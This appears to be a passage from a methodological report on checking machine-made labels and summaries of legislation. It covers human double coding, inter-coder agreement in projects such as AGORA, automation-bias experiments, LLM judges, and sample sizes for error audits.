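The main constraint is expert time. If an expert takes 15 minutes to read and label each bill, a sample of 500 takes 125 hours. A random sample is less useful for rare tags, because a tag that belongs on 1% of bills would apply to only about five of the 500.

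Valid corrections also lead to more cautious conclusions. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false findings 30% to 38% of the time. In the best case, the corrections reduced that to about the intended 5%, but they also made the analysis miss real differences more often, by as much as 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best, with wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases.

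That result seems to contradict Egami and colleagues, who found that adding model labels improved precision. This may be partly because Baumann and colleagues averaged over many tasks that the models did badly, and poor labels add little information. They also counted conclusions about statistical significance, while Egami and colleagues measured the size of the errors. Researchers can calculate the confidence interval with and without model labels on their own data to see whether the labels make it narrower, without having to settle the general question.

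### Greek findings without a check

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, June 2026) reports policy findings that rest on unchecked labels. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to examine the 20 laws that Greek members of parliament cited most often in 2025. The model flagged 312 ambiguities and sorted them into four types: vague terms (45%), details left to later ministerial decisions (25%), circular references (18%) and contradictory clauses (12%). It also checked three laws against nine promises that ministers had made in speeches, three for each law. It classified two promises as kept, two as contradicted and five as deferred to later decisions.

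The paper's abstract presents these results as findings about the Greek legislative process, including a "dominant outcome" of deferral. But its section on limitations explains that nobody had checked the model's output against independent labels in any of its three tasks, which were finding ambiguities, scoring complexity and judging promises. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ask readers to treat the results as exploratory. (Their complexity scores for a larger set of 1,660 laws come from a fixed formula, so this problem doesn't affect them.)

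They also list likely mistakes. The model sometimes flagged standard phrases such as "as more specifically defined" as vague. It may have mistaken transitional provisions for contradictions, and it probably missed circular references that spanned two documents. One published example of a contradiction is a rule that limits the working day to eight hours, followed by an exception for employees who agree to work longer. The exception may seriously weaken the rule, but a general rule followed by an exception is a normal way to write a statute.

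Mistakes of this kind could change the conclusions. About 140 of the 312 flags were for vague terms and 78 were for ministerial decisions. If half of the flags for vague terms were wrong and all the other flags were right, ministerial decisions would become the most common problem. If two of the five promises classified as deferred had been contradicted, contradiction would replace deferral as the most common outcome.

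To check the output, the researchers ran the ambiguity prompt three times on five laws, and the share of each type varied by no more than 3 percentage points. This suggests the output was stable but doesn't show that it was correct. They also searched for a list of set phrases, which turned up 214 ambiguities and largely matched the model's results on vague terms and ministerial decisions. But such a search would also flag a harmless standard phrase if it was on the list.

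Antonakaki and Ioannidis plan to have two legal practitioners review 50 flagged passages, 12 or 13 of each type. This will give a rough idea of precision, although even 12 correct flags out of 12 would be consistent with an error rate of about 22%. They also plan to calculate recall, but the practitioners would need to read a random sample of passages the model didn't flag.

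## Projects in which two people annotate each law

Statistical corrections for a model's errors assume that experts' labels are correct. Experts make mistakes too, so many projects have two people work on each law. In validation, one person labels the law and another reviews those labels. In independent double coding, both people label the law, and neither sees the other's labels until both have finished.

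Validation can improve the labels but gives little indication of how many errors remain. If a validator changes 3 of 100 labels, the first annotator may have made only three mistakes, or may have made ten, seven of which the validator missed. Missing tags are especially easy to overlook because, to notice them, the validator has to read the law with the whole list of tags in mind.

Independent double coding takes more work than having a second person review the first person's codes, because both people code each law from scratch and someone then has to settle their differences. But each disagreement reveals either a mistake or a place where the codebook allows two answers, and the project can calculate a meaningful rate of agreement. Neither method reveals a mistake that both people make.

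### How a law gets into AGORA

AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies, uses validation. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe the procedure at its launch in July 2024. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's current documentation, a document now goes through these steps:

1. One screener decides whether it belongs in the archive, which covers documents that address AI "directly and substantively".
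2. The screener finds the official text, records the title and dates, and usually divides the text into segments, which often match its sections.
3. A commercial language model drafts a summary of the document and of each segment.
4. An annotator reads the whole document, corrects the summaries and decides which of 77 tags apply to each segment.
5. A second annotator, the validator, reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first.
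6. AGORA's leaders settle disagreements under set procedures. Annotators can search a record of earlier questions and answers, which helps them treat similar cases alike.

The tags cover the risks a law governs, the harms it aims to prevent, the methods it uses, the incentives to comply and the sectors it affects. Some distinctions are subtle. For example, bias in an AI system counts as a risk, while the injury or financial loss it might cause counts as a harm. The codebook defines most tags and gives sample passages and keywords for the harder ones. Annotators take turns as validators, so the same person's habits don't always prevail.

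Screening, the first step, is the weakest because validators never see a law that a screener wrongly rejects. Arnold and colleagues hoped to have two people screen each document once they had the staff.

The public dataset includes model-written summaries that nobody has reviewed yet, and flags them with a warning. The warning disappears when the first annotator finishes, and a separate field shows whether a validator has also finished. Researchers who want only records that two people have worked on therefore need to filter by the validation field. The Observatory calls the machine-written summaries "generally reliable and useful" but gives no error rate. It doesn't yet use the model to draft tags, but may later.

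### Would another pair have chosen the same tags?

To test the tags, Arnold and colleagues gave the same 21 documents to two pairs, each with an annotator and a validator. Each pair worked together as usual, but independently of the other pair. The test therefore measures how well a second team could reproduce AGORA's finished labels, which matters more to users than how often individual annotators agree.

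The paper reports an average AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.83. The figure for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. The paper also reports an average of 91.4 for another measure, Guilford's g, with a low of 71.4. For a yes-or-no tag, g is simple to calculate from the share of documents on which the coders agree:

g = 2 × agreement − 1

These figures can't all be right, because AC1 is never lower than g for such a tag. The most likely explanation is that the measures are mislabeled. If 91.4% is the plain rate of agreement, g is 2 × 0.914 − 1, or 0.83, which is the figure the paper gives for AC1. The lowest figures also fit, since agreement on 15 of 21 documents is 71.4% and gives a g of 0.43. The true AC1 would then be somewhat higher than 0.83.

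On this reading, the pairs disagreed on about 139 of 1,617 decisions, or between six and seven tags per document. That is a lot, because the average AGORA document had only 10.2 tags at the time. If the test documents were typical, each pair gave a document about ten tags, and the other pair also chose about seven of them. So when a user sees a tag, another pair would have chosen it only about two-thirds of the time. The overall agreement is high mostly because it counts tags that neither pair used.

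The test shows even less about rare tags. If a tag belongs on 2% of documents, there is a 65% chance that none of 21 randomly chosen documents should have it. Two pairs who correctly left the tag off every document would get a perfect AC1 of 1 without showing that they could recognize a document that needs it. The paper gives only averages and ranges, so readers can't tell which of the perfect scores came from tags that the pairs used.

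Agreement also doesn't prove that the tags are correct. Both pairs used the same codebook and could look up the same past decisions, so they could make the same mistake. Correctness is unusually hard to check with laws because, as Anderson, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Statutory Law and Regulations for Empirical Research*, researchers can't check a measurement of law against anything observable in the natural world. They recommend recording what a law says and interpreting as little as possible. The closest AGORA could come to testing correctness would be to have legal experts apply the codebook to a sample of documents without seeing the existing tags.

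The results may also not hold for AGORA's current system. In 2024 its published tags applied to whole documents, but annotators now tag most documents segment by segment. Two pairs of annotators could agree that a law deals with bias but disagree about which section does.

### The 5% rule for health laws

Public health researchers have more experience with independent double coding, which they call "redundant coding". They use it in policy surveillance, the practice of tracking laws that may affect health and turning them into data, so that they can compare, for example, states with different rules on alcohol.

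In *Creating Legal Data for Public Health Monitoring and Evaluation* (2015), Presley, Reinstein and colleagues asked 15 experts to rate proposed standards from 1 to 5. The statement that reliable legal coding requires redundant coding received an average of 4.3. The experts gave 4.1 to a rule under which two people code everything until their answers match 95% of the time. Under that rule, a second person then codes only 20% of the remaining material, unless the match rate falls below 95%. Some experts worried about the cost, since two people seldom do the same work in traditional legal research.

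Temple University's center for this research teaches the same rule. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Quality Control Coding* (2022), a set of training slides, calls the share of answers on which the coders differ the rate of divergence:

rate of divergence = differing answers / all coded answers

For a study of 50 states in batches of ten, two people would code all of the first ten. If the rate was below 5%, they would both code only two of the next ten. The speaker notes also give a threshold of 10%, above which both people need to code everything, so the advice for rates between 5% and 10% is unclear.

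If 91.4% is the rate of agreement, AGORA's two pairs differed on 8.6% of their decisions. Under Temple's main rule, they would therefore have to keep double coding every document. The comparison is rough, because a validator had already reviewed the labels behind AGORA's figure, and the questions differ in difficulty.

A low overall rate of divergence between coders can hide failures on rare provisions. A project could guard against this by calculating the rate separately for each question and examining the answers where either coder said yes.

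The rule also allows some errors in exchange for lower costs. Suppose two coders differ on 4% of answers, and one of them is wrong each time. If they are equally careful, each is wrong on about 2% of answers, so about 80 of 4,000 answers from a single coder would be wrong.

Temple's training distinguishes two kinds of divergence. An objective divergence is a mistake, such as a typing error or a misread law, and the coder corrects it. An interpretive divergence arises when two people reasonably understand the law or the question differently. The team may then need to reword the question, add a possible answer or collect more law. It must also apply the new rule to the states it has already coded.

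In an Australian study, *Mapping and analysis of laws influencing built environments for walking and cycling*, two people independently coded one of eight states and territories, and their rate of divergence was 5.5%. They clarified the coding rules, and after two more jurisdictions the rate was 2.3%. The clearer rules probably helped, but the coders had also had more practice. They went on to code all eight jurisdictions independently, which is stricter than Temple's rule.

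Near the end of a project, Temple has a newcomer read the protocol and background research, then code a random 20% of the records. The two original coders may agree partly because of decisions they never wrote down, which a newcomer wouldn't know about. If the newcomer's answers differ too often, the team may have to recode the entire project.

For *Impact of State Stroke Systems of Care Laws on Stroke Outcomes*, two legal analysts independently searched for the relevant laws of every US state and the District of Columbia from 2002 to 2018, so each could find laws that the other had missed. AGORA's screening lacks this safeguard. The analysts then independently coded 19 kinds of policy as "required", "required with exceptions", "authorized" or "silent". Unlike most subject tags, these labels would show a change from "must" to "may".

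### Settling a disagreement

Adjudication means settling disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. The *Protocol for creating a dataset of U.S. state alcohol-related firearm laws 2000–2022*, for example, gives the final decision to a supervising attorney.

A tie-breaker or a discussion produces one answer, but another team might not reach the same one. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment, about researchers who coded court rulings, argues that neither is enough if independent coders often disagree. If clearer instructions don't reduce the disagreement, the question may not be suitable for coding.

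Once inspections become optional in the invented Data Brokers Act, one coder might still apply the tag "government inspection", while the other might reserve it for compulsory inspections. A supervisor can settle this case quickly, but the next two coders will disagree again unless the codebook specifies whether a power to inspect counts. Splitting the tag into "duty to inspect" and "power to inspect" might work even better.

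A supervisor who sees only the disagreements will miss any mistakes that the coders share. In AGORA's test, the pairs probably agreed on nearly 1,500 decisions. Reviewing a random sample of agreements would help show how often two people make the same mistake. Projects should also keep each coder's original labels, because the settled answers alone don't show how often the coders agreed.

### Seventy-five items and a better rubric

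A small validation in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement incomplete instructions can cause. It checked labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for invented conversations with AI systems. Each label was "yes", "no" or "not applicable", depending on whether a response met one requirement from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law or a US rule for brokers.

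Three of the researchers independently labelled 75 items without seeing the model's labels. Each pair agreed on 65% to 73% of the items, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.49 to 0.60. When the researchers treated "no" and "not applicable" as the same answer, agreement rose to between 88% and 92%. They mostly agreed on whether a response met a requirement, but disagreed more often about whether an unmet requirement applied at all.

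The model had received a detailed rubric that explained when each requirement applied, but the annotators had seen only the question. In a second round, the annotators received the rubric too and relabelled 35 of the 38 contested items. They did not relabel the other three because they had already unanimously disagreed with the model on those. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was now 0.73, 0.74 and 0.91.

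The improvement was probably larger than these figures suggest, because the first set covers all 75 items and the second covers only those that had caused trouble. But some of the improvement may have come from reading the items a second time. A control group that relabelled them without the rubric would have separated the rubric's effect from that of rereading.

The rubric made the annotators agree with one another more than with the model. Kappa between each annotator and the model was only 0.57 to 0.61 on the contested items. After the second round, all three annotators disagreed with the model's label on 5 of the 75 items, and two of the three did so on another 4. The model's label may therefore have been wrong on up to 12% of the items.

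The annotators were judging conversations against rules, but codebooks for tagging statutes can have the same gap. A tag such as "criminal penalties" needs a rule for bills that create no new offence but extend an existing one to more people. Without one, two careful coders could keep disagreeing no matter how often they reread the bill.

### Twenty jurisdictions and outside experts

Some projects use a second annotator only for difficult cases and rely on outside experts for the rest. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues did this in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026). They covered the European Union and 19 places, such as Japan, Kenya and Brazil, that have no developer of the most advanced AI models. They looked for rules on four subjects, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

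Each jurisdiction was the responsibility of one of five researchers. Language models helped extract many of the provisions from the official texts. Each record includes the exact words of the provision, so a reviewer can check the labels against them. Records made with AI also have a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate any record flagged as low confidence before the team accepted it. No records had a low-confidence flag when the study appeared.

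This saves work, but a second researcher will not look at a wrong record unless someone doubts it and flags it. Outside experts gave some protection by checking the findings for every jurisdiction. They did this in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan, and by reviewing reports for the other seventeen. Experts also resolved differences in translations from Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, which nobody on the team knew well enough.

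An expert who reviews a report on a whole country is less likely to notice one wrong label than a colleague who checks every record. But the experts contributed knowledge that isn't in the legal texts. The team had classified Japanese ministry guidance as soft law, which creates no enforceable duty. The Japanese expert explained that companies understand such guidance to mean "obey". The classification was correct under the codebook, and a second coder would have agreed with it, but it could still mislead readers about the guidance's practical effect.

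The experts also checked the study's negative findings. The study reports that ten jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own, and a single overlooked provision could make that count wrong. Before recording that a jurisdiction had no rules on a subject, the researcher had to run a standard search and send the resulting report to an expert. The search counted as complete only if the expert didn't identify another relevant document. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a search by native speakers might still find something they missed.

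### Estimating the errors nobody found

When two people independently look for errors in the same documents, researchers can also use their results to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two reviewers check a model's tags on the same 100 bills. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. Together they find 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

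The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the errors, the 30 on the first list imply a total of 40. As a formula:

estimated total = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / errors on both lists

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

So about four errors remain, but with numbers this small, the true count could plausibly be anywhere from none to about ten.

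The formula assumes that an error on one reviewer's list is as likely as any other error to be on the other reviewer's list. The table shows what can happen when that isn't true.

| Situation | First reviewer | Second reviewer | On both lists | Errors left, estimated | Errors left, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers, equally noticeable errors | 30 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Second reviewer sees the first list | 30 | 30 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
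| Half of the errors are hard to notice | 24 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Ten more errors that neither reviewer can see | 30 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

In the second row, the second reviewer confirms 28 errors from the first list and adds two. The overlap is large mainly because the second reviewer read the first reviewer's list, but it makes it look as if they have found everything. The estimate therefore doesn't work for validation, including AGORA's normal procedure.

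In the third row, the reviewers work independently, but each finds 90% of the obvious errors and only 30% of the subtle ones. Both lists contain mostly obvious errors, so they overlap more than they would if all errors were equally easy to find. This is likely with legislation, where a wrong tag on a short bill is much easier to notice than a missing tag on a long one. The estimate is therefore usually best read as a minimum.

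The last row shows a shared blind spot. If both reviewers check a summary against an outdated copy of the statute, neither will notice that the law has changed, and the problem won't be detectable from their lists. The same can happen if they misunderstand the codebook in the same way. Using reviewers with different training may help, but it can make the estimate too high. If a lawyer mostly notices wrong penalties and a policy analyst mostly notices missing sectors, their lists will overlap very little even if they have found nearly everything.

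False alarms also make the estimate too high. If four of the errors that only the first reviewer reported turn out to be correct tags, the estimated total falls from 40 to about 35. Someone therefore has to settle the doubtful cases before using the formula. A separate estimate for consequential errors is also useful, because reviewers may find most of the trivial ones and still miss a reversed duty.

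Reviewers who work separately aren't fully independent if both start from the same machine-written labels. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so both may leave the same wrong label in place. To find these errors, at least one reviewer has to label the law without seeing the model's answer.

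## Experiments on checking machine output

Reviewers of machine-made tags and summaries usually see the model's answer before they form their own, and this can affect their judgment in two ways. They may stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring), or trust the machine's output more than the evidence justifies (automation bias).

There seems to be no published randomized trial in which lawyers or policy analysts reviewed machine-made tags or summaries of statutes. The closest experiments used other kinds of text or had law students work on court documents, so applying their results to legislation is an inference.

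### Tags suggested by a model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers used a codebook of 20 tags to tag 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five workers tagged each excerpt. Some groups saw only the text, while others also saw tags that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B had suggested.

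Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the difference. They felt more confident in their answers than workers who saw none.

Workers' labels moved strongly toward the tags GPT-4 suggested. The majority of the five workers chose only 40% of those tags when they were not shown the suggestions, but between 81% and 87% when they were. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference.

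This shift made the models look much more accurate. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when the reference coding came from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 when it came from people who had. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' tags were the same in both comparisons, so scoring a model against labels people made by reviewing its output will probably overstate its accuracy.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed a finding. Workers marked 19 excerpts as showing that someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they had the suggestions, and 4 when they did not.

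The new labels were not necessarily worse. Workers often disagreed even without suggestions, and GPT-4 may have identified themes that they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on working out facts about speakers from their words, for example, a model inferred from the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had overlooked. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which people labelled less accurately when the model's suggestion was wrong.

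The effect may be weaker for trained coders using a detailed legal codebook. It is probably strongest for tags that require judgment, such as whether a bill "substantially" concerns privacy.

### Typing errors and broken rules

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures on screen as an AI's suggestions, but had chosen them and planted errors, so they knew which ones reviewers should reject. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

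Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could find only by applying the study's written definitions. They also rejected some correct figures. Only 21% of reviewers correctly judged a correct figure that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

Overall accuracy was about 67%. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

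If reviewers of legislation behave the same way, they will often notice that a summary has "5,000" instead of "50,000". They will be less likely to notice a tag that breaks a codebook rule, such as a rule that optional inspections don't count as "government inspection".

Half of the reviewers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work discouraged them from rejecting figures. They missed more errors than the other reviewers but raised fewer false alarms, so the two groups' accuracy differed by only about two points. Disagreeing with HUD's deregulation tool also took more work, because staff were asked to write more when they wanted to keep a section it had marked for deletion.

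A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. Neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. People with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors, but this is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

Every group in the experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often. People checking a good model's labels might go through dozens of correct ones before reaching a wrong one, and could become less alert.

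### Law students and court files

The closest legal experiment concerned debt cases in California. When a defendant doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company claiming the debt, but it must first check that the claim meets a list of statutory requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that assesses each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant.

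Students with the assistant were more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The averages are simple means of the seven rows.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78 | 88 | 86 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 94 |
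| Debtor's address | 86 | 91 | 89 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 87 | 92 | 92 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Sworn declaration | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 88 | 93 | 93 |

Students who used the assistant were about as accurate as the assistant alone. They scored one or two points higher than it on four requirements and lower on the last.

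Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether students found the defective cases. With the assistant, they found 18 of the 19 requests that did not match the complaint, compared with 11 without it. But they also rejected about six more valid requests, so accuracy on that requirement stayed at 90%. On two other requirements, students missed more defects with the assistant, two more out of 24 for the address and one more out of 17 for the balance. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

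The trial is encouraging for reviews in which people check facts against quoted passages, and unlike the study by Beck and colleagues, it compared students with and without help. But the paper doesn't report how often students followed a wrong recommendation, so it doesn't show how well they resisted bad advice. Any requirement left unanswered after the ten minutes allowed for a case counted as satisfied, which may have made the unaided students look worse because they were slower. The session lasted only four hours, and Worledge and colleagues note that people might come to rely too much on the assistant over weeks or months.

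Pointing reviewers to the source may help more than giving them a summary. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested AI highlighting and one-sentence AI summaries of legal complaints with 206 law students. Highlighting reduced the students' time by 30% without lowering any measure of quality. The summaries made no difference, and giving students both saved less time than highlighting alone. The paper also describes a 2021 study in which two legally trained employees checked machine-written summaries. One kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, but another kind did not help.

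AI help may also affect strong and weak work differently. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a University of Minnesota trial with about 100 students. At the end, all the students used AI to revise legal memos. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. However, very good and very bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without AI. Since no group revised its memos unaided, the revision stage doesn't show how much of the change the AI caused.

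A trial in which legislative staff review summaries with planted errors would be feasible. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant, and a trial with legislative staff could be much smaller.

### Answers fixed before the reveal

In blind coding, reviewers record their own labels before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* used this order to keep them from anchoring on the model's labels.

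*RITE* (2026), a study of AI agents for online shopping, shows how recording people's judgments before they see a model's can reveal a pattern in the model's errors. Participants judged whether agents had solved 100 tasks, and the software locked their answers before revealing those of an LLM judge. The human majority disagreed with the judge on 24 tasks, and on 22 of these the people thought the agent had succeeded while the judge thought it had failed. After seeing the judge's answers and reasons, participants accepted 84% of its answers, a figure that would not have revealed this pattern on its own. The judge's reasons may have corrected some human mistakes, or they may have persuaded people to accept wrong answers.

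In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (October 2026), Zarzycki compared his own blind labels with those of three Claude models for 60 statements from project instruction files for AI programming tools. His choice of subject area from a list of ten matched each model's only 43% to 50% of the time. But when he saw a model's short description of the subject, he accepted it 95% of the time. Accepting a reasonable description is easier than choosing the same category, so anchoring can't explain the whole gap. If he had recorded only the 95% acceptance rate, he would have had little reason to question the categories.

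Blind coding takes about as long as coding without a model. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, proposes reducing anchoring in less time by showing reviewers two conflicting machine answers instead of a single suggestion. This doesn't help when both answers contain the same mistake.

### Four judges and an incomplete record

Checking output with a second model costs much less than checking it with a second person. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports a November 2026 test of whether LLM judges could detect that an answer relied on a replaced document. The documents were internet technical standards, which, like laws, replace and amend one another. In each of 48 cases, the answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards.

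In one version of the test, the judges also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A program that only looked up each standard in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

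| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The extra information made every judge worse. Gemini raised no objection in any of the 23 cases it missed, so a user would have seen no warning. Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" increased the number Gemini caught to only 6. The instructions offered no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other judges seldom or never did.

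With the warning, three judges again caught most of what they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. With the incomplete record, Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these. With the warning, Gemini objected to 6 and GPT-5.5 to 8, the same numbers as when they had only the texts.

It might be better to run the lookup and Gemini separately and investigate any problem either one finds. The lookup would catch the 24 errors still covered by the record, and Gemini, reading only the texts, would catch 23 of the other 24. Together they would catch 47 of 48 errors, compared with 25 when Gemini had both the texts and the incomplete record. The reviewer would still have to deal with Gemini's 6 false alarms.

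The judges seem to have relied partly on how similar the two documents looked. Given only the texts, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 30 of 33 errors when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but 7 of 15 when they differed. This could be a problem with statutes, because an amending act may have a very different title from the law it changes. The test covered only the replacement of whole documents, and finding one changed subsection in a long act could be harder.

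### When models agree with each other

Projects sometimes have two models label the same text and treat agreement as a sign that the label is correct. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Zarzycki also had the three Claude models label files that people had coded for an earlier study. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between the models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between the models and the people.

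All three models came from Anthropic and may have similar tendencies from training. But Schroeder and colleagues found the same pattern with models from different companies. When they scored Llama's tags against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against people who had not seen suggestions.

This pattern shows that two models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human labels. The pattern alone does not prove that the models shared mistakes, because careless human labels would also lower agreement between people and models, even if the models were right.

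Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no tags wrong. The table shows what happens if someone reviews only the tags on which the models disagree.

| Overlap in errors | Tags on which the models agree | Wrong tags among these | Errors by the first model that the review can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected by chance | 82 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Half of the errors are the same | 90 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
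| All of the errors are the same | 100 | 10 | 0 of 10 |

As the overlap grows, agreement rises but the review catches fewer errors. In the test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on congressional bills described earlier, the models agreed on about 1,240 topics that were wrong.

Models may make the same errors because they were trained on similar data, given the same faulty prompt or given the same outdated copy of a law. Using models from different companies can help with the first problem but not the other two. Automatic checks of quotations and figures are useful partly because they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a model.

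### High confidence in repealed rules

People can also save work by reviewing only the labels the model is least confident about. *Double Triangle Annotation* calls this the dominant way of combining human and machine labeling. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites research in which choosing items this way could replace 9% to 33% of human labeling in software engineering without significantly changing agreement between annotators.

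Reviewing only the answers a model is unsure of misses the errors it makes with high confidence. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*) gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers had adapted the cases from established ones and removed names, dates and places to make them harder to recognize. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15% and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. A review limited to answers with a confidence below 9 would have missed all of these errors.

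The chatbots did worst on the ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments. The amendment made it harder for courts to refuse to order someone to carry out a contract. ChatGPT answered 7 correctly, Perplexity 6 and Meta AI 5. Each chatbot was right on at least 80% of the first 20 cases, which were about more settled rules. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the new rule, but they had no way to test this.

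The prompt probably increased the chatbots' confidence, because it told them to answer as senior judges and give a definite verdict. Some of the law was also unsettled. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to other uses of these systems. But a project that relies on confidence scores should also check a random sample of high-confidence labels, especially for recently amended laws.

### What each kind of review can catch

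No study appears to have compared the common kinds of review on the same laws. The table combines results from the experiments with reasoning about the invented Data Brokers Act, in which an amendment makes annual inspections optional.

| Review | Errors it can catch | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the summary alone | Contradictions, typing errors, implausible figures | An invented fine, a duty that should be a power, anything left out |
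| Reading the summary against the source | Invented provisions, wrong thresholds, "must" instead of "may" | Omissions, if the reviewer looks up only what the summary mentions, and changes missing from an outdated source |
| Coding blind before seeing the model's tags | Missing tags, and wrong tags that look plausible | Mistakes that the person and the model both make |
| Reviewing low-confidence items | Errors on texts the model found difficult | Confident errors, such as applying a repealed rule |
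| Auditing a random sample | Errors of any kind that the auditor can recognize, with an estimate of how common they are | Most individual errors, because they fall outside the sample |

A reader who has only the summary has no reason to question the sentence "The Commissioner must inspect large data brokers each year." Checking it against the amended section would take seconds. Finding an omission takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the law first and then check whether the summary covers it.

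### What 300 clean checks prove

A random audit can limit how common errors are likely to be, even if it finds none. If the true error rate is e and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is

chance = (1 − e)ⁿ

If 1% of labels are wrong, an audit of 300 random labels would find no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). So an auditor who finds no errors in 300 random checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For any audit that finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level.

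| Random checks, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the auditor finds one error in 300 labels, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If auditors notice only 31% of errors, as reviewers did with rule-based errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, finding none in 300 labels shows only that the error rate is below about 3.2%. Having auditors label the sample without seeing the model's output would reduce this problem. The 300 labels should also come from 300 different bills, because a model that misreads one bill may get several of that bill's tags wrong.

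### Why rare tags need their own samples

A model can have an error rate below 1% on a rare tag and still miss every bill that should have it. If a tag belongs on 50 of 10,000 bills and the model never assigns it, the error rate for that tag is only 0.5%, and a random audit of 300 bills has a 22% chance of finding no errors.

To check a model's tags, reviewers can sample bills with a given tag separately from bills without it. Checking tagged bills measures precision, and checking untagged ones reveals what the model missed. *How Far Did They Go?* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2026) used this approach to check machine-made labels for comments by covert AI agents. The researchers reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases for one kind of label and found no systematic errors.

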